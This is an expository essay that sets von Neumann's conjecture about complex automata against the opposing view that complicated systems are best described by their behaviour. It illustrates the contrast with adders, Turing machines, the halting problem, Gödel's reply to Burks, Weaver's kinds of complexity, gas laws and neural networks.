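# Describing simple and complex systems by mechanism or by behaviour

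## Describing a system by its parts or by its outputs

People commonly describe a machine, organism or computer program either by what is inside it or only by which outputs it gives for which inputs. A system's *mechanism* is its parts, the connections between them and the rule each part follows. Its *behaviour* is the outputs it gives for its inputs under all the conditions it could meet, including those it never meets.

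There are two competing principles for when to describe a system by its mechanism and when to describe it by its behaviour. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann conjectured that describing what a machine does is shorter than describing its structure when the machine is simple, but that the reverse may be true when it is extremely complicated. The other principle is that simple systems should be described by their mechanism, while complicated ones are easier to describe and predict from their behaviour. Whether the two principles are really opposites depends on what counts as a description of behaviour, which can mean at least two very different things.

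The distinction is older than von Neumann's lecture. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined a "behavioristic" study as one that examines an object's output and how it relates to the input, deliberately leaving out the object's structure. They contrasted this with "functional" analysis, the study of inner organisation. Readers of both texts can easily confuse the terms, because von Neumann used the "functioning" of a network to mean which inputs lead to which outputs.

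### Three descriptions of an adder

A computer processor contains a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers, each a row of 64 binary digits, or bits, that are either 0 or 1. The phrase "adds two 64-bit numbers" is the circuit's *specification*, a short statement of what a system is supposed to do.

The mechanism takes longer to describe. The circuit consists of logic gates, each of which takes in two bits and gives out one by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The circuit adds place by place from the right, as taught at school. Each place has three bits to add, one from each number and the carry from the place before, and a block of five gates, called a full adder, turns them into a sum bit and a new carry. Sixty-four of these blocks make 320 gates. The rightmost place has no incoming carry, so it needs only a two-gate half adder, which reduces the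 total to 317. *Smaller Circuits for Bit Addition* (Goncharov, Kulikov and Levtsov, 2025) gives the general figure as 5*n* − 3 gates for two *n*-bit numbers, a proven minimum when the circuit may use any gate with two inputs.

There is also the full table of behaviour, with one row for every possible input. For a single full adder it is short:

| Carry in | Bits from the two numbers | Sum bit | Carry out |
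|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

The whole circuit has 128 input bits, so its table has 2^128 rows, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A device that printed a billion rows a second would need about 10^22 years to finish.

Whether the adder's behaviour is simpler to describe than its mechanism depends on how the behaviour is described. A wiring list, which describes the mechanism, has to record which of the 16 possible two-input rules each gate follows (4 bits) and which two of the circuit's 445 signals feed it (9 bits each). That comes to 22 bits a gate and about 7,000 bits altogether, less than a kilobyte. The specification describes the behaviour in a line of text, so it is shorter than the wiring list. The table describes the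 same behaviour with 65 output bits in every row, or about 2 × 10^40 bits, which is more than 10^36 times the size of the wiring list. Two people could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the adder, both correct, because one compared the wiring list with the specification and the other compared it with the table.

How short a description can be depends on what the reader already knows. The adder's specification fits on one line because readers learned addition at school. A reader who hadn't would need a definition, and the usual one, which uses places and carries, nearly describes the circuit. The wiring list can also be shorter if the reader knows what a full adder is, because we can then write "a full adder, 64 times, each carry feeding the next".

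A description of a system's mechanism always includes some description of behaviour. Von Neumann proposed to treat the elements of an automaton as "black boxes", devices with known responses to known stimuli, whose inner structure need not be disclosed. The adder's wiring list treats gates the same way, giving each gate's rule but leaving out the transistors inside. What counts as the mechanism therefore depends on how far one takes the system apart.

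### Complete and partial descriptions

A *complete description* determines the output for every possible input. The adder's wiring list and its table are both complete. The specification "it adds two 64-bit numbers" is also complete if the circuit has 65 output bits, enough for the largest possible sum. If the circuit has only 64, the specification is false for large inputs, and a complete one must also say what happens to the lost carry. A *partial description* determines only some outputs, or determines them only approximately or on average. For example, "two even numbers give an even sum" determines one output bit in a quarter of the table's rows. "Random inputs give outputs that average about 2^64" is true and might be useful, but it doesn't determine the output in any row.

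Saying that a machine multiplies is an everyday example of an approximate description. Von Neumann pointed out that when a machine built for 10-digit numbers multiplies two of them, it gets a 20-digit product and has to discard half the digits, so its output is the product plus a small round-off error. The description is therefore partial, but excellent for most purposes.

A record of observed outputs is partial in a different way. It gives the exact output for each input tried, but the other outputs can't be inferred from it without an assumption about the pattern. Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) describes a case from his own university in which such a record could cover only a tiny fraction of the whole table of inputs and outputs. A newly installed computer had, according to its documentation, a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, and Dijkstra considered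 how to establish that the circuit was correct. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and although each took only some tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The multiplier would perform practically none of them in its working life, but its users couldn't know in advance which ones they would want, so they needed every one to be right. Testing a sample could not establish that, and Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to take the structure of the mechanism into account.

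His example also shows the difference between a system's specification, which is what it is supposed to do, and its behaviour, which is what it does. The two are easy to confuse in the adder example. A faulty gate in a multiplier changes its behaviour but not its specification.

There is no need to choose between a short partial description of a system and a long complete one. A summary of a system's behaviour is nearly always shorter than a full account of its mechanism, but a summary of the mechanism would also be short.

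### What a description is for

People want descriptions for different purposes, so length is not the only measure. In a second set of lectures, from 1949, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), von Neumann distinguished between talking about an object, predicting its properties and producing it, and treated the difficulty of each separately. A fourth purpose is to explain why the object does what it does.

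The specification describes what the adder is about as well as any description could, though it also fits every other adder, including a person adding on paper. Anyone who can add can predict a particular sum from the specification alone, while someone who cannot add can get the same answer more slowly by following the bits through all 317 gates. The table would also give the answer, if it could exist.

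A specification does not determine which circuit to build, since more than one can satisfy it. Goncharov and colleagues discuss the related task of adding five single bits. The standard construction from full and half adders uses 12 gates, but a less obvious arrangement uses 11. Both circuits give the same output for every input, so their behaviour alone cannot show which one was built.

Explanation often requires the mechanism too. Suppose an adder starts giving some sums that are too small by exactly 1,048,576, and gets the rest right. The specification is enough to show that these sums are wrong, and one could see from a log of the errors that they are all off by the same amount, 2^20. But explaining the errors requires knowing the wiring. A dead output wire at the twenty-first binary place, which is worth 2^20, would produce this pattern. The processor has an adder in the first place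 because programs need sums, and one can explain that without describing the gates.

### Finite automata, Turing machines and universal machines

Von Neumann made his conjecture about automata in general, and the arguments over it draw on three ideas from the theory of computation.

A *finite automaton* is a device with a finite number of internal states and a rule that fixes, for each state and each input, the next state and the output. An adder that receives two numbers one pair of bits at a time, starting from the right, can be a finite automaton with just two states, "carry 0" and "carry 1". Its rule is the eight-row table above. This automaton adds numbers of any length with a fraction of the parts of the 64-bit circuit, but it takes more time because it needs one step for every place. Its states are its only memory, so no finite automaton can multiply numbers of unlimited length, because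 the intermediate results eventually need more memory than any fixed number of states can provide.

A *Turing machine* is a finite automaton with an endless tape to write on. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Alan Turing (1936) divided the tape into squares, each with room for one symbol, and let the machine scan one square at a time. The current state and the scanned symbol together determine what the machine writes on the square, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes a machine that adds two numbers. Each number *n* is written as a block of *n* + 1 ones, with a single 0 between the two blocks. The machine erases the leftmost 1, moves right until it reaches the 0, changes it to a 1, returns to the left end, erases one more 1 and halts. For 3 + 4,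 it starts with blocks of four and five ones and finishes with a single block of eight, which stands for 7. The whole mechanism consists of four working states and six rules, but a table of its outputs for every pair of numbers would be infinite. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that for anything a step-by-step method can compute, there is a Turing machine that can compute it.

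A *universal machine* is a Turing machine that can simulate any other. Turing showed how to write any machine's rules as a string of letters, its "standard description", and how to turn that string into a number. For a four-state machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, the number he gave has 47 digits. If the universal machine's tape contains a machine's standard description, the universal machine will print the same sequence as that machine. Von Neumann thought this no more mysterious than the ability to read a dictionary and a grammar and follow their instructions. The universal machine's rules never change, so every difference in what it does comes from the tape.

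The universal machine also makes it harder to say what counts as a complete description. The one-line description "It imitates whatever machine the tape describes" seems to cover every case. The logician Kurt Gödel suggested a stricter standard in a letter that Arthur Burks printed in his edition of von Neumann's lectures. Under this standard, a description is complete only if some mechanical procedure can extract the answer from it in every case. No finite description of the universal machine's behaviour is complete in this sense, and only an endless list of instances would be. A finite description of the adder's behaviour can meet both standards.

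### Neural networks and language models

A *neural network* is a system of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. In the early version by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which von Neumann described in 1948, a unit fires when the number of active excitatory inputs reaches its threshold and no inhibitory input is active. A unit with three excitatory inputs and a threshold of 2 computes the carry in a full adder, because the carry is 1 exactly when at least two of the three input bits are 1.

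Modern networks give each connection a number called a *weight*. A unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and gives an output that depends on the total. With weights, the sum bit is also easy to compute. A second unit receives the three bits with weight 1 each and the carry with weight −2, and fires when the total reaches 1. If two bits are active, the total is 2 − 2 = 0 and the unit stays off, but if all three are active, the total is 3 − 2 = 1 and it fires. So two units with seven weights replace the five gates of a full adder, and 128 units can add 64-bit numbers.

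Whoever picks those seven weights has to know what the units are for, but *training* doesn't require that knowledge. A program starts the network with random weights, runs it on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The units in such networks give graded outputs instead of 0 or 1, so that a small change in a weight has a small, measurable effect. The result is a *learned system*, whose internal numbers come from training on data and not from a designer. A network trained on a million sums might go on to add correctly in all 2^128 cases, or only in cases that resemble its examples, and the people who trained it would not have specified either outcome. They would have written the training recipe, meaning the architecture, objective, learning rule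 and data, which is another candidate for the best description of such a system.

A *language model* is a neural network trained on text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To produce a reply, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the network again and repeats. Developers usually train the model further so that the text it produces serves as conversation or completes a task.

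The adder's three descriptions look very different for a language model. The mechanism can be inspected in a way that no brain can, because anyone who has the file can read every weight, often many billions of them, and the rules for combining them are ordinary arithmetic. The table of behaviour is impossible to write out, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, inputs of just 100 tokens already require 10^500 rows.

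A language model's behaviour is harder to summarise in a few words than an adder's. "Predict the next token" is exact as a training objective, but it does not specify which token a particular model will rank first after a given text. "Answer questions helpfully" is closer to what the developers want, but it is so vague that two careful people can disagree about whether a reply complies. An engineer designing an adder starts from the specification and works towards the gates, whereas anyone describing a language model has to start from the weights and a sample of outputs, and may find no sentence that describes the model as well as "it adds" describes the circuit.

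## Von Neumann's view that complicated machines are best described by their structure

Von Neumann suspected that no sentence could describe the human visual system as well as "it adds" describes an adder. He argued this to psychologists and biologists at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena in September 1948, and again in the second of five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. In Pasadena he called it "quite possible" that an extremely complex network is simpler than any statement of the principles it embodies. In Illinois he went further, saying that formal logic gave good reason to expect this. The wording of the Illinois lecture is less reliable, because Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures after von Neumann's death, had only a typescript with gaps and unintelligible passages, and he rewrote much of it.

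### The McCulloch–Pitts result

Von Neumann's argument starts from McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 theorem that a network of idealised neurons can produce any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. In his version, every neuron has a threshold of 1 or 2, stays off if any inhibitory input is active, and responds after a fixed delay.

The sum bit of a full adder illustrates how to build such a network. The bit is 1 in four of the eight rows of the adder's truth table. In three of those rows, exactly one input is active. Each of these rows has its own detecting unit, with a threshold of 1, an excitatory connection from the active input and inhibitory connections from the other two. In the fourth row, all three inputs are active. One unit with a threshold of 2 detects the first two, and another combines its signal with the third input. A final unit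 fires if any of the four rows is detected, and a few extra units delay the faster signals so that they arrive at the same time as the slower ones.

The same method works for any finite table, but it needs a detector for every row whose output is 1. For one output bit of the 64-bit adder, that means about 2^127 detectors, although 317 gates can produce all 65 bits. So the theorem guarantees that some network exists but not that it is small, and later counting arguments show that most large tables have no small network.

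Von Neumann valued the theorem as a reply to people who thought the nervous system did things that no mechanism could do. If they could describe those things exactly, a mechanism for them had to exist. Some had argued that human behaviour is not quantitative, apparently assuming that in any quantitative mechanism, if *a* is stronger than *b* and *b* is stronger than *c*, then *a* must be stronger than *c*. In Illinois von Neumann drew a network of three neurons in which signal *a* overrides *b*, *b* overrides *c* and *c* overrides *a*. Each neuron is excited by one of the three signals and inhibited by the signal that overrides it.

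He also drew a simple learning circuit. It counts how often signal *b* follows signal *a*, and once the count reaches 256 it fires whenever *b* arrives, even without *a*. Such circuits were no harder to draw than to describe in words, and he concluded that an exact verbal description differs little from a wiring diagram.

At the symposium, von Neumann had stated the theorem too broadly. "Multiply two whole numbers of any length" is a complete description in words, but no finite network can do it, because the network would run out of memory. A historical column in Communications of the ACM notes that McCulloch and Pitts claimed the power of Turing machines only for networks joined to tapes and scanners. The Illinois version avoids the problem because it covers only inputs that arrive between two chosen times.

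The theorem also applies only to behaviour that somebody has already described exactly in words, and von Neumann doubted that anyone could describe everything a brain does that way.

### Triangles and the visual brain

His example was recognising a triangle. It is easy to define a triangle as three straight lines of any size arranged in a certain way. But people also recognise triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their sides, with only the corners marked, or drawn only as a shaded patch. One can describe these cases too, but each makes the description longer. Von Neumann thought that a full catalogue would be exceedingly long and might also be unavoidably vague about borderline cases.

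Triangles are a tiny part of the resemblances people see between shapes, which are themselves a tiny part of what von Neumann called visual analogy, the general ability to see one thing as like another. In Illinois he added the example of the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. What someone sees depends on their whole personality and history, so a complete description of how they interpret pictures would have to include the effects of their past.

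Von Neumann then compared this endless description with the size of the visual brain. He took it to be about a fifth of the whole brain, or some 2 billion relays, his word for switching elements such as neurons. He was not sure that any description of visual analogy would be simpler than a description of those relays and their connections. In the 1948 paper he had suggested that in this domain a real object might be "the simplest description of itself".

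Such a description would still be long. If, for illustration, each of the 2 billion relays received signals from a thousand others, naming the source of one connection would take 31 bits, and the whole wiring list would fill about 8 terabytes. The table of behaviour would be far longer, since even pictures of 1,000 by 1,000 black or white points give 2^1,000,000 possible inputs. Von Neumann doubted that the visual brain has a third description, as the adder does, that is complete and much shorter than the wiring list.

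The triangle example shows that a description of behaviour becomes unmanageably long if it lists every case, but it does not prove that no simpler description of the behaviour exists. Someone who had never heard of addition and tried to describe an adder by listing sums would never finish the list either. They might conclude that the circuit was its own simplest description, because they had missed the rule for addition.

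However, the two cases differ in a way that favours von Neumann. People wrote a specification for the adder before building it, and that specification determines which outputs are errors, but nobody wrote one for the visual brain. If "visual analogy" means whatever human brains treat as alike, including their illusions and odd borderline judgements, a short rule that got the borderline cases wrong would be only a partial description. Ward Halstead, a psychologist who took part in the discussion, complained that his field could describe virtually no class of behaviour as precisely as von Neumann had described his machines.

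### A list of everything the brain does

After the lecture, the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether there was a catch in the condition that a problem must be put into words. Von Neumann replied that the real difficulty was to describe the functions of the nervous system in few enough words to read in a lifetime. He nevertheless thought it quite likely that people could write a purely descriptive account of the brain's outwardly visible functions in 10 or 20 years. They could then use the McCulloch–Pitts result to draw a fictitious network that carried out all of these functions. He suspected that this network would be much larger than the real brain, possibly too large to fit into the physical universe, and asked whether the true problem had not been lost in the process.

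This answer is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. A person writing 2,000 words a day for 20 years would produce about 15 million words, or roughly 90 megabytes of text. A thousand such writers would produce about 90 gigabytes, around a hundredth of the 8-terabyte wiring list for the visual brain alone. If their account were complete, the brain's function would be far shorter to describe than its structure, the opposite of what he had conjectured. His answer and his conjecture are compatible only if the 20-year account is partial, listing the kinds of things brains do without specifying how a particular brain responds to a particular picture. He didn't say whether he meant a complete account or a partial one.

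The length of a description and the size of a network built from it are different quantities, so a text one could write in 20 years might require a network larger than the universe. For example, "Say whether White can force a win from this position" completely describes a task in chess in one line. A network that stored the answer for every position would need more than 10^40 entries. A much smaller network might exist, but the one-line description doesn't show how to build it.

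The brain fits inside a skull, so its structure must contain economies that a list of its functions leaves out. Von Neumann therefore restated the problem as finding a network that performs the brain's functions within the brain's actual volume and power supply, and is simple enough for genes to set up. He also wanted to know the principles of its organisation and how it avoids lethal malfunctions for decades.

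The condition about genes complicates the idea that the brain is its own simplest description. In the same paper, von Neumann remarked that a gene probably contains only "general pointers, general cues" rather than a complete description of the object whose construction it stimulates. If so, an organism can grow from instructions much less detailed than a list of its parts. He thought nobody would really understand natural processes without trying to grasp such simplifying principles.

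### Why function reveals little about mechanism

Another of von Neumann's reasons for turning to structure concerns what can be inferred from behaviour, rather than how long a description is. He gave it in a letter to Norbert Wiener, who wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* with two others. Lamm's *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders* dates the letter to 29 November 1946 and places it among McCulloch's papers at the American Philosophical Society. Istrail and Marcus's *Turing and von Neumann's Brains and their Computers* quotes it at length.

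In the letter von Neumann complained that the work of Turing, McCulloch and Pitts had left the study of the brain "rather worse than before". They had proved that suitable neural mechanisms could do anything a definite procedure can do, and that even a single mechanism could be universal. Von Neumann reasoned that if there is a neural network for every such function, then learning that the brain performs a certain function rules out very little about how it is wired. He concluded that studying how the organism functions could give no further clues to the neural mechanism without "microscopic" work on the cells themselves.

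In Illinois, von Neumann showed how to build memories of any size from idealised neurons, then argued that the brain probably doesn't store most of its memories this way. Because real neurons tire after firing, such a circuit would need about six to twelve of them for every bit. He put the brain's memory, very roughly, at 10^16 bits and its neurons at 10^10, so the memory circuits alone would need millions of times more neurons than the brain has. A network of this kind could match the brain's behaviour perfectly but work by a different mechanism.

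McCulloch drew a similar conclusion in the 1948 discussion. His results proved that a nervous system could compute any computable number, but they did not show how it carried out any particular operation. He said that understanding this requires the wiring diagram. He had taught neuroanatomy while in medical school, but until a year or two before the symposium he had no physiological reason to ask an anatomist for the precise detail of any structure. He envied von Neumann for working on machines that came with a blueprint. He said that a psychiatrist is given an "alien, or enemy's, machine" and knows only that it is giving wrong answers.

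In the letter, von Neumann was equally pessimistic about the tools for looking inside the brain. He compared neurology to studying the ENIAC, an early computer with about 20,000 vacuum tubes, with no instrument smaller than about two feet across and no intervention more delicate than a fire hose. He wrote that the brain had a million times more units than the ENIAC, even counting only its digital part, and was also closely linked to a system of hormones. According to Lamm, he proposed that researchers study viruses and bacteriophages instead, because they are simpler than cells and there was some hope of understanding them completely.

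The argument about inference is much more secure than the conjecture about length, but it doesn't depend on complexity. It applies equally to the two small circuits for adding five bits, whose outputs are identical. It is also weaker when an observer knows more than the machine's function. An observer who knows how much space and power a machine uses, how fast it responds and what errors it makes can rule out many mechanisms without opening it, as von Neumann ruled out the memory circuits by counting neurons.

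### The halting problem

Von Neumann supported the conjecture with a result from logic. He told his Illinois audience that Turing had proved that one can build an automaton that does anything any automaton can do, but not one that predicts the behaviour of every automaton. The best-known result of this kind concerns the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding, for any Turing machine and starting tape, whether the machine will eventually stop.

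The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a machine H always solved the problem. Given the description of a machine and its starting tape, H would always finish, and would output "yes" if that machine stops and "no" if it runs forever. We could then build another machine, D, which takes the description of any machine M and runs H to determine whether M stops when its tape contains M's own description. If H outputs "yes", D runs forever, and if H outputs "no", D stops.

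D's tape can hold D's own description. If D then stops, H must have output "no", which means D runs forever. If D runs forever, H must have output "yes", which means D stops. Both cases are impossible, so H cannot exist.

Von Neumann put the point in terms of time, saying that no automaton can predict how many steps another automaton will take to solve a problem. Burks's commentary reconstructs what he probably meant. Each machine, together with its starting tape, is given a number *t*, and *n*(*t*) is the number of steps machine *t* takes to print its first zero, or 0 if it never prints one. A machine that could compute *n*(*t*) for every *t* could also decide whether any given machine will ever print a zero, and Turing had shown that no machine can do that. The Busy Beaver function measures the longest run that eventually stops, and this soon becomes impossible to compute, even for machines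 with very few states.

The theorem rules out a single method for predicting whether any given machine will stop. No such method exists even for all the tapes one could give to a universal machine, since each tape may describe a different machine. Some machines are still predictable. For example, a short proof shows that the machine that adds by joining two blocks of ones always stops.

### Burks's question and Gödel's answer

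Von Neumann thought logic was more directly linked to the length of descriptions. He attributed to Gödel a theorem that a description of an object belongs to a higher logical level than the object and is therefore "asymptotically" infinitely longer (the transcript's wording is uncertain). He admitted that he was twisting the theorem a little. Burks knew of no such theorem, and while editing the lectures he wrote to Gödel to ask which one von Neumann could have meant.

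Burks had thought of two candidates, but both seemed to support the opposite conclusion. The first was Gödel's code, which gives every formula a number that can be regarded as a description of the formula. In some cases, though, the number can be specified more briefly than the formula itself. The second was a 1936 theorem about the lengths of proofs. Under this theorem, some statements can be proved in both a weaker and a stronger logical system, but moving to the higher level, the stronger system, makes their shortest proofs shorter by as large a factor as one likes.

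In his reply to Burks, Gödel first warned that he had never discussed the matter with von Neumann and could only guess. He thought the theorem in question, which Alfred Tarski had also proved, was that a sufficiently rich language cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if it was false and false if it was true. Defining truth for that language requires a richer language with more abstract concepts.

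Gödel accepted that this supports part of von Neumann's claim. Describing what a mechanism does can sometimes be more involved than describing the mechanism, because it requires concepts of a higher type. But he added that this implies nothing about the number of symbols, where the relationship "may very well be in the opposite direction", as Burks had suspected. For the adder, for example, "sum" is a more abstract concept than any needed to list the gates and wires, but it makes the description much shorter.

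So the theorem von Neumann probably had in mind does not support his claim about length. Gödel suggested a better argument, based on the universal machine and on his strict standard for a complete description, which must yield every answer mechanically. A finite description of the universal machine's behaviour that met this standard would let us determine for every tape whether the machine stops, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable. A complete description of the machine's behaviour would therefore have to be infinite, while its mechanism is finite, so the ratio of their lengths is infinite. Gödel proposed that the universal machine might be the limiting case of finite mechanisms, for which the ratio would be finite but could grow very large. He wrote that this leads immediately to von Neumann's conjecture.

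### From the universal machine to finite ones

Gödel's claim about the universal machine follows from Turing's theorem. Extending the claim to finite machines is only a suggestion, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

A finite machine has no halting problem. If its input stays fixed, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever, so running it for long enough always shows what it does. For 2 billion relays that are either on or off, this could take up to 2^(2 billion) steps, which nobody could ever carry out. But the conjecture is about the length of descriptions, not the time needed to find out what a machine does.

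For the same reason, the structure of a finite machine is always a complete description of its behaviour, provided the reader knows how to run it. The shortest complete description of the behaviour can therefore never be much longer than the shortest description of the structure. This fits the cautious version of the conjecture from 1948, that the object might be its own simplest description, but not the statement in Illinois that a highly complicated object is simpler than its description, unless the description may not mention the parts.

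The limiting case is also less helpful than it looks. The most obvious finite approximation to a universal machine is the same machine with a tape of limited length, say a million squares. Its table of behaviour is immense, but its structure can be described briefly by giving the rules and the number of squares. Adding a procedure that runs the machine until it stops or repeats itself makes this a complete description of its behaviour, because the procedure settles every case. As squares are added, the table grows enormously while the complete description hardly grows. The ratio that Gödel hoped would increase towards infinity therefore doesn't increase at all here, unless the description must also yield its answers quickly.

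A universal machine need not have many parts either. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, von Neumann made the first attempt to find the universal machine with the fewest states and symbols in his 1945 lectures on high-speed computing. The search later became a popular game, and later versions of the machine have only about two dozen rules. The infinite gap therefore appears in a machine with far fewer parts than the 64-bit adder, while an adder can have millions of gates without such a gap. So if the conjecture holds above some level of complication, we can't find that level by counting parts.

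The rest of the 1948 paper is about self-reproduction, where von Neumann also believed there was a threshold. Below it, machines can only build machines simpler than themselves, and above it they can build copies or even something more complicated. To show that self-reproduction was possible, he outlined a construction. One part of the machine builds whatever a set of instructions describes, a second copies the instructions, and a third makes the first two act in turn and puts the copied instructions into the new machine. If the instructions describe these three parts, the machine reproduces itself. He offered no comparable construction for the conjecture about descriptions, and no example of a finite machine that provably has no complete description shorter than its wiring.

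### George Dyson's laws

The historian George Dyson (2019) later stated the conjecture more confidently in *The Third Law*, as the second of three laws of artificial intelligence. The first law, which he attributes to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, is that an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. The second, which he attributes to von Neumann, is that a complex system is by definition its own simplest behavioural description, and that any attempt to reduce its behaviour to a formal description makes things more complicated. The third is that no system is both simple enough to understand and complicated enough to behave intelligently.

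Von Neumann's version was more tentative. He said that it was "not at all certain" that a real object might not be its own simplest description, and that a formal description "may lead to something less manageable". Dyson drops these qualifications and defines a complex system as one with no simpler description, which makes his law true whatever anyone discovers. A short and complete account of the visual brain would show that von Neumann's suspicion about it was wrong, but under Dyson's definition it would show only that the visual brain was not complex.

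The third law has no counterpart in von Neumann's argument. A system may have no short complete description and still be understandable in many respects, and he gave an example in the 1948 discussion. He imagined a machine that makes one error in 10^10 operations and needs 10^12 operations to solve a problem, so it makes about 100 errors per problem and is useless. Three such machines can compare results after each operation and continue with the value on which at least two agree. They then fail only if two of them err at the same step. If their errors are independent, the chance of this during a problem is 10^12 × 3 × 10^−20, or about one in 33 million. This calculation explains why the three machines are reliable together, even though it doesn't describe what they compute or how they are wired.

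He also expected understanding to improve. Immediately after stating the conjecture, he said he still believed that understanding highly complicated automata, and the central nervous system in particular, required a new, essentially logical theory. He thought logic might have to adapt to neurology to a greater extent than the reverse. He concluded that existing notation might be unsuited to the brain, whereas Dyson concludes that intelligence and understanding exclude each other, and gives no argument beyond stating the law.

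Dyson's claim that the third law has a loophole, because people can build something without understanding it, is better supported. Von Neumann thought it unlikely that anyone could build automata much more complex than those of 1948 without a very advanced theory of automata and information. Computing machines then had from a few thousand to tens of thousands of elements. Engineers have since built processors with tens of billions of transistors, mostly by combining blocks they understand. Developers have also trained language models with many billions of weights, and no theory comparable to the one von Neumann wanted explains what those weights do.

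## The view that complicated systems are best described by their behaviour

In the autumn that von Neumann spoke in Pasadena, the mathematician Warren Weaver published an article about problems that become easier as the number of parts grows. People who hold the reverse of von Neumann's conjecture rely on cases like these. They argue that a description of a complicated system's behaviour is often all anyone needs, though few of them claim that it describes the system completely.

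### Weaver's three kinds of problem

Weaver's *Science and Complexity* (1948) uses billiards as its example. Nineteenth-century mechanics predicts the path of a single ball well, and with more work it can handle two or three. With ten or fifteen balls the theory still applies, but the calculation takes too much work to be practical. Weaver then imagined a huge table with millions of balls colliding. Nobody could trace any one of them, but one could calculate how many balls hit a stretch of rail each second, or how far a ball travels on average between collisions.

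He called the single ball a problem of simplicity and the millions of balls a problem of *disorganised complexity*, in which each part moves erratically but the averages are orderly. Having many parts isn't enough for statistical methods to work. They would fail if someone lined up the balls in a row and sent them off in parallel, because the balls would never hit one another.

Weaver thought that most of biology and economics belonged to a third group, *organised complexity*, where many factors depend on one another in a structured way. His examples include what a gene is, how an organism ages and what determines the price of wheat. He wrote that statistics could not handle these problems, but hoped that electronic computers and teams of scientists from different fields could.

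His division therefore supports the behavioural view only for disorganised systems. A brain is organised, and so is a language model, because training adjusts the weights until they work together. Anyone who describes either one the way physicists describe a gas has to explain why its organisation doesn't matter.

### A gas and its few variables

Four litres of air at room temperature contain about 10^23 molecules. To describe their state at one instant, we would need three numbers for the position of each molecule and three for its velocity, or 6 × 10^23 numbers in all. The gas's behaviour in a cylinder follows a much shorter rule:

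*PV* = *NkT*

*P* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *N* the number of molecules, *T* the temperature above absolute zero and *k* a constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. For 10^23 molecules in 0.004 cubic metres at 293 kelvin (20 °C), the pressure is about 101,000 pascals, which is ordinary atmospheric pressure. If a piston halves the volume and the temperature stays the same, the pressure doubles. Robert Boyle published this relation between pressure and volume in 1662, about two centuries before physicists worked out how molecules produce it.

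The rule is reliable because the pressure is the sum of a huge number of tiny impacts, whose random variations mostly cancel. For *N* molecules, the relative size of the remaining variation is roughly 1/√*N*, which is 10% for 100 molecules and about three parts in a trillion for 10^23. So the behaviour of a gas becomes easier to predict as the number of molecules increases. The description is still partial, since it doesn't specify where any molecule is, but people who use gas cylinders don't need to know that.

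### Are neurons too different from molecules?

Some neuroscientists have used the gas to argue that a compact description of the brain's activity should exist too. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, objected that atoms in a gas are identical and interchangeable and have a short memory, whereas each neuron may be unique and has a memory that effectively goes back to the animal's birth. Swapping two molecules of the same kind leaves a gas unchanged, but swapping the incoming connections of two neurons in a trained network usually changes its outputs.

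Averages can be dependable even when the parts of a system differ and are affected by their pasts. Another of Weaver's examples is a life insurance company, whose customers differ in age and health and have histories going back to birth. Suppose it has 100,000 customers whose risks of dying this year vary widely but average 1%. It should expect about 1,000 deaths. If the deaths are independent, the standard deviation is at most √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31, which is about 3% of the expected number of deaths. The differences between customers even make the total slightly more predictable, because people with very low or very high risks add little uncertainty. The company needs many customers whose deaths are mostly independent, so an epidemic would be a much bigger problem for it than the differences between customers.

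There is similar evidence for neural networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which simple laws describe coarse statistics of training, including the scaling laws that relate a network's average error to its size and data. These averages are regular even though the weights are not interchangeable and retain the effects of earlier training. The paper compares this research to statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles. It calls for accurate predictions of the average case rather than guarantees about the worst case, and says the theory should not try to describe everything.

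The objection therefore fails for averages, though it remains strong for particular outputs. An insurer can set its prices without knowing which customers will die, but someone who asks a language model about a drug dose needs that particular answer to be right, and the model's average error doesn't determine whether it is. Lillicrap and Kording make the related argument that a compact model couldn't do what a brain does in a world that can't be described compactly. They accept that a lossy model of eye movements, for example, could be useful for prediction, but for learned systems they would rather describe the learning than its result.

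### Ashby's black box

The psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby turned the behavioural view into a method in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In his example, an engineer receives a sealed box with some inputs and outputs. The engineer tries different inputs and records the sequence of inputs and outputs, which Ashby called the protocol. Everything the engineer can learn about the box this way is a rearrangement of that record.

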